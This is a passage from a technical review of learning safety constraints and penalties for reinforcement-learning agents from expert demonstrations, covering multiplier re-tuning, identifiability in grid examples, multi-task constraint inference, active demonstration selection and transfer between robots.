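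The multiplier may also have a ceiling. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026), a case study of heating and cooling in buildings, compares a fixed penalty with a multiplier that can rise only to a set maximum. If a new task needs a higher multiplier than that, re-tuning fails for the same reason a fixed penalty does. The multiplier also limits only the average violation, so it doesn't guarantee that any single step meets the requirement. A third method in the study targets each step by using a model of the building to replace the agent's action with one the model predicts will meet the requirement, but such a model must be available.

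Nangue Tasse and colleagues re-tune the penalty without setting a budget. Their agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state, and receives a penalty equal to the difference whenever it enters an unsafe state. If the new task gives larger rewards, the estimated values rise and so does the penalty. The agent only has to know which states are unsafe, which a learned constraint provides. Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that in simulated navigation tasks, agents trained this way reached their goals while avoiding hazards, whereas earlier methods, including one with a multiplier, often broke the rule. If this holds in other settings, a learned rule could transfer as a penalty that adjusts itself.

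In the main experiments of Yue and colleagues, the learned costs and fixed penalties differed in size as well as in re-tuning. The colour scales for the learned costs run up to about 15, 6, 12.5 and 2.5 in the four grids, while the strongest fixed penalties were around 0.4. Even with a multiplier of 1, the largest learned costs in each grid would have been at least six times the strongest penalties. Running the fixed penalties again at the same scale as the learned costs would have shown how much of the gap between the methods remained.

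### Why soft constraints are harder

Under a soft constraint, which allows some violations, a larger penalty can restore safety but not the intended behaviour. In the grid with the hole, an agent with a budget of 0.5 should cross in half its runs. A penalty above 2 stops it from crossing at all, and a penalty of exactly 2 gives it no reason to prefer crossing half the time to any other rate.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is a general limit of fixed weights. In its example, an agent moves between a central area and two regions it has to monitor. From the centre it must go to a region, and from a region it can stay or return to the centre. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible in the centre. The best policy always chooses between its two options with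 equal probability, which gives each place a third of the time.

No ordinary reward with fixed weights singles out the policy that the constraint requires. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for each step in the centre and a fixed number of points for each step in a region. If a step in either region is worth less than 1 point, the agent spends half its time in the centre, so it can't spend a third in each region. If one region is worth more than 1 point per step and more than the other region, the agent stays there permanently. If both are worth exactly 1, every policy earns the same, so the agent has no incentive to share its time equally.

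This seems to contradict the earlier theorem that the best multiplier gives the penalised problem the same optimal value as the constrained one. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that theorem in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, using the fact that an agent can mix policies. If one policy earns more and another violates less, some third policy achieves any weighted average of their rewards and violations. The trade-off curve between reward and violation therefore never bends inward, so maximising a weighted sum of the two doesn't miss any of the best trade-offs.

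The theorem is about the optimal value and doesn't identify a policy. In the monitoring example, the best weights are 1 for both regions, so every policy earns 1 point per step. (Strictly, the required shares must be just under a third, because the theorem needs a policy that exceeds them.) Subtracting a third of a point for each of the two requirements leaves a third, which equals the share of time that the best policy spends in the centre, as the theorem implies. But every policy reaches this value, even one that never leaves the first region. Hugessen and colleagues write that the best multiplier, known in advance, would let the penalised problem solve the constrained one exactly. This is true of the value but not always of the policy.

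This problem doesn't arise with hard constraints, because a penalty above the minimum makes every violation strictly worse than complying, so no ties remain between safe and unsafe policies. Massiani and colleagues likewise prove that penalties work when the allowed risk is zero, but they give an example with a small allowed risk where the only suitable penalty makes every policy equally good.

The multiplier method deals with ties by continually switching between policies. When the agent has neglected a region, that region's multiplier rises until the agent goes there, then falls once the agent has stayed long enough. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour over time satisfies the constraints and comes close to the best possible reward, even though no single policy along the way does. An engineer who stops training and keeps the latest policy and multiplier may therefore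 end up with an agent that never visits one of the regions.

They remedy this by making the multipliers part of what the agent observes. The agent learns in advance how to act for every combination of multipliers, and the multipliers keep changing while it works. In a test with four regions that required 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the agent's time, all 100 runs met the requirements. The agent also needs no retraining for a new budget, because the budget only affects how the multipliers change. Nor does it need retraining if the whole task reward is multiplied by a constant, provided that it has practised with large enough multipliers, because doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the multipliers. A new goal or new dynamics would still require training.

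Even the optimal values of the penalised and constrained problems can differ when the target's dynamics are uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a constraint must hold across a range of possible dynamics. In that example, no multiplier makes the two values equal unless the range shrinks to a single possibility. Re-tuning is therefore better justified when the agent can train in the actual target environment than when it has to prepare for several.

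Another approach lets the agent track how much of its budget it has used in the current run, and penalises it only for exceeding that budget. In a grid experiment, *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) found that the agent performed well and met the constraint only when it had both the running total and the penalty. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that one such method applies the whole accumulated cost in the step where the agent exceeds the limit, and that this sudden jump is hard for a network to learn. With a running total, being over budget becomes a state to avoid, like the hole in the grid, so a large enough fixed penalty can work again. However, the rule is stricter than before because it limits every run instead of the average, and the penalty still has to be large enough for the new task's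 rewards.

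## What demonstrations of a single task leave undetermined

An agent has to apply even a well-tuned penalty in the right places, and demonstrations of one task rarely show where those are. Take the grid with the hole again, and suppose it has three rows of five cells. The agent starts at the left end of the middle row, the goal is at the right end, and each step loses a point. The expert steps up at once, walks along the top row and comes down on the goal. This shows that seven cells are safe, including the start and the goal. Any of the three cells between the start and the goal, or the five in the bottom row, could be forbidden.

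Each of the eight cells the expert didn't visit could be allowed or forbidden, which gives 256 possible rules. The expert's six-step detour makes sense only if something blocks the four-step straight route, so we can exclude the 32 rules that leave all three middle cells open. The other 224 all explain the path perfectly. They include a rule that forbids only the hole and one that forbids every cell the expert didn't visit, a trivial answer that fits any demonstration of any task.

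Chou and colleagues counted the rules consistent with demonstrations in a five-by-five grid with diagonal moves and a U-shaped forbidden area. Of about 33.6 million possible rules, 262,144 allow the first demonstrated path, and 11,648 of these also forbid every shorter path. Demonstrations with other starts and goals reduced the number to three but no further. Two cells remained in doubt because every shorter path through one also went through the other.

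### A new goal

Suppose the hole also covers the cell below it, and the new goal is the bottom-right corner. Every five-step route there crosses the hole, so the shortest safe route goes over the top and takes seven steps. An agent that learned to avoid only the upper half of the hole walks along the bottom row and falls into the lower half. An agent that forbids every unvisited cell never falls in, but it can't reach the new goal either, because nobody visited that corner in the source task.

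Of the 224 rules, 112 forbid the new goal and 12 allow a five-step route across the hole. The other 100 allow the safe route, although some of them also allow an unsafe one of the same length. If the expert always takes the same path, watching a thousand demonstrations doesn't change these numbers.

A different six-step path would have revealed more. If the expert had walked right up to the hole, gone round it and returned to the middle row, an observer would know that the cells on either side of the hole are safe and that only the hole could be blocking the straight route. That would leave 128 possible rules, all of which forbid the upper half of the hole. An expert who keeps well clear of a danger tells an observer less about where it is.

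### Which actions reveal a ban

In their paper on exploration, Yue and colleagues set out what a cost function must look like to explain an expert. They assume that the program knows what the expert does in every state where it has a permitted action, and that either the constraint is hard or the expert never chooses at random. They then compare the expected cost of each action with that of the expert's behaviour from the same state:

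- If the expert takes the action, the two costs must be equal.
- If the expert never takes the action but would have earned more by doing so, the action must cost more.
- If the expert never takes the action and would have gained nothing by it, the action must not cost more.

For a hard constraint, this means that the cost is zero except on the tempting actions, where it can be any positive number.

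The first two conditions follow from the expert's behaviour, but the third comes from looking for the smallest set of forbidden actions. If the true rule also forbids something nobody had a reason to do, such as entering a hole in a corner, the true cost function fails the third condition. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm missed the ban on moving diagonally up and to the left for a similar reason.

An expert with two equally good routes may simply pick one, so the other doesn't necessarily break the rule. Yue and colleagues' formal conditions permit such routes. In introducing those conditions, however, they write that a route must break the rule if it earns as much as the expert's but doesn't overlap with it. In the grid, that would rule out the detour along the bottom row even if it had no hole in it.

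Even when the expert would benefit from entering a forbidden region, demonstrations reveal only the region's boundary. Chou and colleagues prove that an observer can be certain only about forbidden states within one step of the boundary, because any path that goes deeper has to cross it first. This boundary may be that of the backward reachable tube instead of the failure set. An agent that moves like the expert can't get past the boundary without entering the states next to it, so it doesn't need to know the interior. But a faster agent could step over those states and land in forbidden ones that the observer never identified.

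### Breaking the tie

Preferring the fewest constraints excludes the trivial answer but doesn't identify the hole in the grid, because forbidding any one of the three middle cells would explain the detour. Scobee and Sastry's method would choose among the three by likelihood. If routes can have at most six steps, forbidding the hole leaves eight possible routes, and forbidding either of its neighbours leaves six. These routes all take six steps and are equally likely, so the observed route has a probability of one in eight under the right rule and one in six under a wrong one. The method would therefore forbid a neighbour, and would correct the mistake only once demonstrations had passed through both neighbours.

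This preference suits a target task with the same dangers that got in the source expert's way, but it is risky when the new task leads the agent into places the expert had no reason to enter, such as the bottom row.

Continuous problems have no cells to count, so programs select for sparse costs instead. Liu and colleagues mention the ℓ₁ norm, which adds up the sizes of the costs. This sum is 3 whether the program puts a cost of 3 on the hole or 1 on each of the three middle cells. The straight route has the same total cost under both functions, but a new route that crosses only the hole incurs three times as much under the first. Re-tuning the multiplier can make up for the lower cost, but the agent will then avoid the two harmless neighbours as well.

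Another assumption is that the expert sometimes acts suboptimally. Liu and colleagues relate this to bounded rationality, the idea that people settle for good-enough decisions. If the expert has some chance of taking every permitted action, an action that never appears in a large set of demonstrations is probably forbidden. In the grid, if only the upper half of the hole were forbidden, four of the eight six-step routes would go over the top and four underneath. The chance that ten six-step walks would all go over the top is one in 1,024, so an observer could reasonably suspect a danger below as well.

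By assuming a noisy expert, the agent can therefore detect a ban even if obeying it did not make the expert's route any worse. But this inference relies on the expert choosing evenly between equally good routes. Someone who always passes obstacles on the left would produce the same ten walks, and the agent would then avoid a harmless row in every later task.

Chou and colleagues also try a preference for smooth regions, in which neighbouring cells tend to be both safe or both forbidden. With this preference, they recovered a U-shaped region without error in one test. It would be less suitable for scattered hazards, such as potholes.

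### How much freedom a penalty has

Learning a penalty leaves even more undetermined, because the program may put the penalty anywhere. According to Yue and colleagues, a correction to the reward explains the expert's behavior as long as it makes no unused action worth more than the expert's. The correction can even include bonuses. If the agent loses a point for every step, it still behaves like the expert when it gets a bonus of half a point for each step in the bottom-left corner. If the new task doesn't deduct points for steps, the agent may stay in the corner to collect the bonus.

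A noisily rational expert reveals more. Some freedom remains even then, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe it exactly. For any function v that gives each state a number, the reward

r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v in the next state)

produces the observed policy π, where α measures how randomly the expert acts. The grid has 15 cells and four moves, so a reward function consists of 60 numbers. The policy supplies 45 of them, since the four probabilities in each cell must add up to one. The remaining 15 are the values of v, which the program can choose freely. Knowing the task reward doesn't help, because the penalty is just the recovered reward minus the task reward and is equally uncertain.

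As long as the dynamics stay the same, this freedom doesn't affect which policy is best, because the v terms cancel from one step to the next and leave only the value at the starting state. That remains true when the program adds the penalty to a different task reward. So in principle, a penalty learned from a noisy expert can transfer to a new goal despite the ambiguity.

But the result doesn't extend to absolute bans. If the expert never takes an action, the logarithm is minus infinity, so no finite penalty fits.

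### When a reward carries to new dynamics

The freedom becomes harmful when the dynamics change. The program computed the expected v in the next state from the old dynamics, so the terms no longer cancel in the new environment. Villin and colleagues also point out that demonstrations in the source environment, however many there are, provide no information about the reward of a state that can't be reached there.

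Cao and colleagues show that observing the same expert under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. A more patient expert gives more weight to later consequences, which helps separate a dislike of a place from a dislike of where it leads. Skalse and colleagues (2023) also established that a single environment leaves the reward open to potential shaping, which is the freedom to choose v. Rolland and colleagues (2022) gave an exact test of whether two environments differ enough to determine the reward up to a constant, which checks the rank of a matrix built from the environments' transition probabilities.

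These results assume perfect knowledge of the expert's policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that two environments can pass the rank test and still be of little use when the policy is only approximately known. Their example has two states, and the expert earns a point for each step in one of them. In the first environment, the agent's actions have no effect on which state it moves to. In the second, one action in one state has a slight effect. A reward with the opposite sign, which favours the wrong state, explains the expert's behaviour perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second. In a third environment, the agent can choose whether to stay in the good state, and the reversed reward makes it prefer to leave.

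They therefore replace the yes-or-no test with an angle that measures how much the two environments differ. If both experts are nearly optimal for the recovered reward, the bound on its loss in any new environment is inversely proportional to the squared sine of half this angle. A reward learned from a single expert has a guarantee only for dynamics close to the original. All these guarantees weaken as the expert becomes more consistent.

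Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this in a windy grid, with one expert acting in a north wind and the other in an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments differ more, and the recovered reward then transferred better to a south wind and to a windless grid with rearranged controls. The experiment used between a thousand and a million demonstrations from each expert, far more than most robotics projects could collect from people.

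### When the task reward is wrong

Suppose the grid has no hole, but a person dislikes the draughty middle cells and would give up three points to avoid them. The straight route is then worth −7 to this person and the detour −6, so they take the detour. An observer who knows only about the penalty for each step concludes that something in the middle is forbidden.

The mistake matters when the task changes. If each step loses ten points, the straight route is worth −43 to the person and the detour −60, so the person puts up with the draught. An agent that stored the preference as a hard constraint still takes the detour. An agent that had learned a fixed penalty of 2.5 would correctly take the straight route.

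An error in the other direction makes the observer miss real rules. If the observer believes that steps carry no penalty, the detour appears to sacrifice no reward and gives no reason to infer a hole. The known task reward therefore determines which actions count as tempting, and so which bans the program can detect.

Chou and colleagues assume a known task cost because, they argue, representing a constraint as a penalty makes it unclear whether a person made a movement to avoid the penalty or to do the task better. Scobee and Sastry's experiment with volunteers suggests a practical safeguard. They learned the task reward from walks across the same floor before the obstacle was there, so a habit that appeared in both sets of walks would be part of the reward and wouldn't look like a constraint. This requires demonstrations from before the rule applied, which are rarely available for rules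 such as keeping a safe distance from other cars.

*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) treats both the task cost and the constraint as uncertain, and looks for states that are unsafe under every combination of the two that fits the demonstrations. This avoids false certainty, but the more task costs the program has to allow for, the fewer states it can classify conclusively.

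### Imperfect experts

Demonstrations can also mislead when the expert makes a mistake. Scobee and Sastry's method treats everything in the demonstrations as permitted, so a single walk across the hole would rule out the correct constraint. The method would then have to attribute the detours to something else or infer a weaker constraint.

An inefficient expert causes the opposite problem, because an observer can mistake a clumsy detour for obedience to a rule. Chou and colleagues allow for experts whose paths cost up to a fraction δ more than the best possible path. A shorter path is then certain to break the rule only if its cost is below the demonstrated cost divided by 1 + δ. In the grid, the detour costs 6. If δ is 0.4, the limit is about 4.3, so the straight route, which costs 4, must be unsafe. If δ is 0.5, the limit is exactly 4 and the observer learns nothing, because the expert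 could have taken the detour even if the straight route were safe.

They use a less drastic version for demonstrations in which people steer a simulated car around a box and between trees. They treat a path as certainly unsafe if its cost is less than 90 per cent of the demonstrated path's cost. Between 90 and 100 per cent, the probability that the path is unsafe falls steadily from one to zero. The program found the general shape of the forbidden area, but with larger errors than in their other tests, which they expected because some of the labels were wrong.

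Villin and colleagues' transfer guarantees for learned rewards still hold when the expert is imperfect, with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best policy. This includes cases where the program's estimate of how randomly the expert acts is wrong. For learned constraints, however, it is difficult to guarantee a cautious estimate from suboptimal demonstrations, according to *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, because the amount of reward an expert loses has no known general relation to how badly the expert violates the optimality conditions.

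### Keeping the uncertainty

A program can consider many possible rules instead of settling on one. If all 224 rules in the first example are equally likely, the seven-step route to the new goal has an even chance of being safe, because its only unknown cell is the goal. The five-step route along the bottom row has five unknown cells and a one in 32 chance of being safe. An agent that compares these chances correctly takes the seven-step route over the top, without working out where the hole is.

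The result depends on the starting assumptions. If the agent initially gives each cell only a 10 per cent chance of being forbidden, then after the demonstration the seven-step route has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and the five-step route has a 59 per cent chance. The agent must then decide whether saving two steps is worth the extra risk. The low starting probability still expresses a preference for few constraints, but people can examine and change it.

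Chou and colleagues offer a version without probabilities. For each cell, they assume it is safe and use a solver to check whether any rule still fits the demonstrations. If none does, the cell is definitely forbidden. In the grid, this test proves no cells forbidden when the expert keeps its distance from the hole, but it proves the upper half of the hole forbidden when the expert walks up to it. The cells proven forbidden usually cover only part of the danger, so for safety an agent should also be wary of cells that could be either safe or forbidden.

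Liu and colleagues list three ways to handle demonstrations that cover only part of an environment: Bayesian methods, variational inference (a faster approximation to Bayesian inference) and confidence estimates. Zhang and colleagues object that uncertainty-aware methods still have the agent collect data by acting in the environment, where it may break the rule it is trying to learn.

Their own 2026 method needs only safe demonstrations. It relies on an optimality condition called complementary slackness, under which a constraint influences the expert's path only where the path touches the constraint's boundary. One term in the training objective therefore pulls the boundary towards the states the expert visited. This helps if the expert goes as close to the limit as the rule allows, but if the expert leaves a wide margin out of habit, the term would tend to make the rule too strict. The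 method's synthetic violations also come from near the demonstrations, so they can sharpen the boundary there but provide no evidence about a hole on the far side of the room.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) avoid choosing a rule. When their agent reaches a state that doesn't resemble the demonstrations, the program finds the closest demonstrated state and discourages the agent from valuing its own action above the expert's action there. The agent can still enter unfamiliar states and learn to return to familiar ones, but it has little incentive to prefer the unfamiliar states. The method assumes that nearby states are about equally safe, which isn't true at the edge of a hole. Its value estimates also include the source task's reward, so a new task would require new estimates, even if the program kept its test for familiar states.

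## Learning one rule from several tasks

People tend to obey the same safety rules across tasks, so a program can search for one rule that explains their behavior in several of them. In the fifteen-cell grid whose hole covers the middle cell and the one below it, the expert's six-step path above the hole is consistent with 224 possible rules. If a second goal is the cell just in front of the hole, one step to the right of the start, the expert steps straight into it. This eliminates every rule that forbids that cell and leaves 96. If a third goal is just behind the hole, the expert again goes above the hole and comes down to the goal. That leaves 32 rules, which all forbid the middle cell and differ only in the bottom row, which the expert never entered.

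### One constraint for all the tasks

Kim and colleagues extend their three-level search to K tasks, each with its own known reward rₖ. The program solves

max over c of the sum over all tasks k of [max over λₖ, min over πₖ of J(πₖᴱ, rₖ − λₖc) − J(πₖ, rₖ − λₖc)].

Each task has its own agent and its own multiplier, but all tasks share the cost function c. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* points out that many other constraint-learning methods amount to solving this problem.

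The program first discards every candidate constraint that any expert would have broken. In each round, it trains one agent per task under the current constraint, allowing no violations. It then changes the constraint to maximize how much more the agents violate it than the experts do, averaged over all tasks and all rounds so far. With a single task, the program tends to forbid everything the expert didn't visit. Adding tasks limits this, because the program has to leave open any cell that lies on another expert's route.

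Lindner and colleagues prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that one shared penalty can't always explain the experts on two tasks. Kim and colleagues respond that their method scales the cost separately for each task.

The reply works for a rule with one cost function, but the rule in the proof's example has two. An agent chooses between two actions and may take each at most half the time. One task rewards both actions equally, and another gives a point for the second action only. A cost of 1 on the second action explains both experts, with multipliers of 0 and 1. If a third task gives a point for the first action only, the same cost would need a multiplier of −1, which the method doesn't allow, so the program would have to learn a second cost function.

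### What the guarantee requires

Kim and colleagues prove that a constraint learned from enough tasks also works on new ones, on average. They assume that the training tasks and new tasks are drawn independently from the same distribution and share the same dynamics and rule. The set of candidate constraints must be finite and include the true one, and each candidate must have at least one policy that satisfies it. The experts must obey the true rule on average, and the program must be able to solve each constrained problem.

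Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, one of the learned constraints leads to policies that do almost as well as the experts. Averaged over tasks, these policies incur at most 3εT more true cost than the experts, plus an error that shrinks with more rounds of training, and earn at most 2εT less reward, where T is the number of steps in a run and ε is the chosen accuracy. The number of tasks required grows with (T/ε)² but only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

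The bound is too loose to help an engineer decide how many tasks to collect. For the grid's 256 possible rules, with runs of ten steps, an accuracy of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the formula in the proof gives about 185,000 tasks. Even with that many tasks, the bound allows three units of extra cost per run, where each step costs at most 1. The guarantee is also an average, so the agent could break the rule badly on a rare task.

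Identifying the constraint exactly takes even more. Kim and colleagues' conditions require as many different expert policies as there are state-action pairs, which is 60 in the grid. Each expert must use up the whole budget and try every move in every cell at least occasionally, so an expert who obeys a hard ban doesn't qualify. Kim and colleagues consider exact identification too strong a goal, since an agent only needs the rule to be right where its tasks give it a reason to go.

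### A maze with ten goals

Their main test uses the Ant robot in a simulated maze divided into a ten-by-ten grid. Walls cover 36 of the 100 cells. The robot can walk through them but incurs a cost of 1 for each step inside. It starts at the top or bottom of the left side, and each of the ten tasks has its goal in a different cell of the right-hand column.

| How the program learned the walls | False wall cells | Goals blocked |
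|---|---|---|
| From one task | 15 | 7 of 10 |
| Ten separate constraints, averaged | 16 | 6 of 10 |
| Ten separate constraints, forbidding any cell that one of them forbids | 33 | 10 of 10 |
| One constraint from all ten tasks | 0 | 0 of 10 |

All four maps include every real wall, so the constraint learned from a single task would have kept the robot safe but stopped it from doing most of its tasks. When the constraint was learned from all ten tasks, the agents matched the experts' reward and violations after one round of learning, and later rounds filled in the rest of the maze.

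Kim and colleagues didn't test the most natural way to combine the ten separate constraints, which is to forbid only the cells that all ten forbid. A cell that any expert crossed would then usually count as safe. The comparison therefore shows that data from several tasks help, but a program may not need to learn from all the tasks at once. The experiment also didn't test the program on an eleventh goal. It measured how well the program recovered the walls, and we can expect good performance on new goals in the same maze from that result. All the demonstrations came from one kind of robot, so the experiment didn't test combining demonstrations from robots with different dynamics.

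One task can be enough if the program is given the form of the rule. In another test, the Ant had to stay under a speed limit of 0.75 or on one side of a sloping line, and the program had to find only the limit or the slope. After ten rounds, its error was 0.006 for the speed and less than 0.001 for the slope. Kim and colleagues' version of the 2018 method by Chou and colleagues was off by about 0.25 and 0.31. Kim and colleagues had to replace the method's original way of finding better trajectories because it would have needed far too many samples for a robot this complex.

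### Safe mixtures

Kim and colleagues' method requires the reward for every task. Lindner and colleagues avoid this requirement by learning only which kinds of behaviour are safe. They describe a behaviour by a list of totals, such as how often a driver speeds and how often they tailgate. They assume that each safety rule limits a weighted sum of these totals.

Suppose one safe driver speeds 20 per cent of the time and follows too closely 4 per cent of the time, and for another safe driver the figures are 4 and 20 per cent. An agent that does each 12 per cent of the time is halfway between them, and it must be safe too. To see why, let f₁ and f₂ be the two drivers' lists, φ the weights in a rule and ξ its limit. If φ·f₁ ≤ ξ and φ·f₂ ≤ ξ, then for any share w between 0 and 1,

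φ·(wf₁ + (1 − w)f₂) = w(φ·f₁) + (1 − w)(φ·f₂) ≤ ξ.

This is true for any φ and ξ, so the program doesn't need to be given them. It doesn't need to be given the drivers' goals either, and the drivers needn't have been good at achieving them.

With more drivers, the safe set consists of all mixtures of their lists. This set has flat sides, and the program can write each side as an ordinary cost function with a budget. For a new task, the agent maximises the new reward within these budgets. Every policy within these budgets is safe if the demonstrators were safe and the program measured their totals accurately.

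The same argument shows why the method can be too cautious. An agent that speeds 4 per cent of the time and follows too closely 4 per cent of the time seems safer than either driver, but no mixture of the two gives those figures, so the program rules it out. The program has no information that speeding is bad, and the demonstrations are consistent with a law that requires drivers to keep up with the traffic. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set of policies is guaranteed to be safe, because for any policy outside the set, some rule would explain all the demonstrations and forbid that policy.

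More demonstrations enlarge the learned safe set, and if the experts' goals vary enough, it eventually includes the best safe policy for a new task of the same kind. If the true safe set has 100 corners, the theorem requires about 15,200 demonstrated policies to guarantee a 95 per cent chance of matching that best policy.

Kim and colleagues object that this agent only replays what the experts did, so it may do very badly on a new task. That description fits Lindner and colleagues' tests in ten-by-ten grids, where the list records visits to individual cells. When the goals changed but the dynamics didn't, their method did exactly as well as a program that picks the best of the demonstrated policies.

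The objection is weaker when the list is shorter. In a simulated junction, all the demonstrators turned left or right, and the new task was to go straight on. The list covered only speeding, following too closely, collisions and leaving the road. The agent learned to go straight on safely, and it earned high rewards once it had about 200 demonstrations. When it couldn't find a policy within the safe set, a default controller kept the car stopped in front of the junction. By leaving the direction of travel off the list, the designers assumed that direction has nothing to do with safety, and so supplied part of the rule themselves.

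### A penalty learned from mistakes

Several tasks can also reveal how large a penalty should be. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) splits a person's reward into a known task reward and a hidden part, θ, which stays the same in every task. θ covers concerns such as health, money and moral principles, and gives each state a value between −1 and 1.

If the program can design the tasks, it can find θ by varying the reward for staying in each state. The person can either stay or leave for a reference state worth 0. Suppose a task gives a reward of 0.5 for staying in a draughty cell and the person leaves. They must dislike the draught by at least 0.5, so the next task raises the reward to 0.75. Each choice halves the range of possible values, and the program can test every state at once. Ten tasks are enough to find all the values to within about 0.001.

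A single demonstration usually shows only that a penalty is above some minimum, whereas these offers also give a maximum. The offers don't work for an absolute ban, because a person who would never enter the hole turns down every one. The estimate then approaches −1, the lowest value the method allows, and a larger task reward would outweigh that penalty.

Usually a program can't choose its tasks. In that case, it proposes a policy for each task as it comes, and the person gives a demonstration whenever the policy is worse than their own by more than ε. The program keeps track of the values of θ that are still possible by enclosing them in an ellipsoid, and it acts as though the centre were correct. Each mistake lets it cut the ellipsoid through the centre and draw a smaller one around what is left. The total number of mistakes is therefore at most

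2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε),

where d is the number of unknown values. This holds however many tasks there are, even if an opponent picks them and their dynamics differ. For the fifteen-cell grid, where d is 14 because the reference cell needs no value, and with ε at 0.1, the limit is about 2,100 mistakes. Amin and colleagues also prove that in the worst case the number must grow at least in proportion to d.

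The program may never discover θ, despite the limit on mistakes. If the same task comes up every day, the program can copy the first demonstration and learn nothing more. It may then make a mistake on an unfamiliar task. For a safety rule, that could mean the agent walks into the hole, unless the person checks each policy before the agent carries it out.

### Variety or form

Amin and colleagues show in theory that a penalty can benefit from varied tasks as much as a constraint can. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, tested this on a simulated robot arm. Their experts moved the arm at a set speed in every task. They gave the program the reward for each task, and it had to learn the preference for that speed as an extra reward.

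When the program learned from 60,000 demonstrations of one task with one fixed target, the agent it trained during the process learned the right speed. But a new agent trained from scratch with the finished reward didn't, even on the same task. The next experiment used more varied demonstrations, but still of one type of task at a time, such as closing a drawer. New agents reached 82 to 93 per cent of the intended speed on the type of task used to learn the reward, but only 20 to 50 per cent on four other types. Glazer and colleagues found that training on several types at once solved the problem. They kept the form of the rule the same, so the improvement came from the variety of tasks.

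Lindner and colleagues instead compared several methods on the same varied demonstrations. In the grids, three methods that learned penalties, including one that knew the experts' rewards, all produced unsafe policies. At the junction, agents with learned penalties mostly avoided crashes but broke rules that got in the way of the task, such as the speed limit. They broke these rules much more often when the task changed, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

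Training on varied tasks therefore seems to solve a different problem from choosing between a constraint and a penalty. Varied tasks help a program learn where a rule applies, whichever form the rule takes. They don't ensure that a fixed penalty is large enough for the next task, and no fixed penalty can fully express the soft limits that Lindner and colleagues used. Penalty size wasn't a problem for Glazer and colleagues' reward, because their method assumes that every task reward lies between zero and the same maximum. A penalty also suits a preferred speed better than a ban would, because the preference has to be weighed against the task. None of these experiments included a shared penalty with a multiplier re-tuned for the new task, which might combine the advantages of constraints and penalties.

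Demonstrations from people with different preferences may not vary in the ways needed to learn a constraint correctly. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) mixed ten walks by experts who liked grass with ten by experts who liked rocks, all in a six-by-six grid where water was forbidden. Their program sorts the walks by preference, learns a reward for each group and looks for cells that, if forbidden, would make the walks more likely overall. It found the water, but it also forbade ordinary cells that neither group had entered. All the experts had the same start and goal, so parts of the grid went unexplored despite their different preferences.

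### Choosing the next demonstration

A program that can ask for demonstrations can choose useful ones instead of waiting for them. In the fifteen-cell grid, suppose it has seen only the first walk and can ask for one more. A walk along the top row from corner to corner would remove none of the 224 rules. A walk between the two cells on either side of the hole's lower half would leave only four. The expert has only one shortest safe route between those cells, up one side of the hole and down the other. That route shows that all the cells beside the hole are safe and that both halves of the hole are forbidden, which leaves only the two bottom corners in doubt.

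The program has to choose this walk before it knows where the hole is. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and its uncertainty at every point. They fit it to the places where earlier demonstrations touched the edge of the forbidden region, then draw several plausible versions of the region from it. On the edge of each version, the program finds the point where the estimate is most uncertain. It then picks a start and a goal on opposite sides of that point, so that the shortest safe route between them is likely to run along the edge there. The program adds the new demonstrations to the data and repeats the process.

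Qiu and colleagues compared this with picking starts and goals at random. In simulations of a small vehicle and three curved obstacles, their program misclassified 0.04, 0 and 0.44 per cent of the points they checked, while random choice led to errors of 2.12, 0.88 and 5.08 per cent. With a simulated quadcopter, the error was 0.81 per cent for their program and 5.77 per cent for random choice. The advantage was much smaller for a rectangular obstacle and a simpler vehicle, at 2.38 against 3.08 per cent. These figures compare accuracy after the same number of rounds, so they don't show how many random demonstrations it would take to match the program's accuracy.

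The method requires knowledge of the dynamics and of what the expert is trying to minimise, which was path length in these tests. The simulated demonstrations came from an optimiser, which follows the edge of an obstacle more closely than a person would. The program also accepts starts and goals that have only a 55 per cent chance of being safe under its model, or 30 per cent in some cases, so a person might be told to start inside an obstacle. A refusal would reveal something about the rule, but the algorithm has no step for learning from it.

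## Transfer experiments with new goals, bodies and objects

A robot given a constraint learned from another robot doesn't need its own demonstrations. Anwar and colleagues tested this by transferring a constraint learned from the four-legged Ant robot to two other robots. The true constraint forbade every position with a horizontal coordinate below −3, and the Ant earned reward for moving away from the origin. The new robots were an Ant with two disabled legs and the same reward, and the Point robot, which earns reward for moving anticlockwise around a circle of radius 10. About 40 per cent of that circle lies in the forbidden region, so the constraint interferes with the Point robot's task.

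For each new robot, they kept the learned network fixed and trained an agent with a fresh multiplier, using five random seeds. They compared the results with two baselines. The first was a classifier trained to distinguish the expert's trajectories from those of an agent without the rule. The second adapted GAIL, an imitation method that trains an agent until a classifier can no longer tell its behaviour from the expert's. This baseline adds log ζ to the task reward, where ζ is the classifier's output, which is close to 1 for expert-like behaviour. It has no multiplier, so it learns a penalty.

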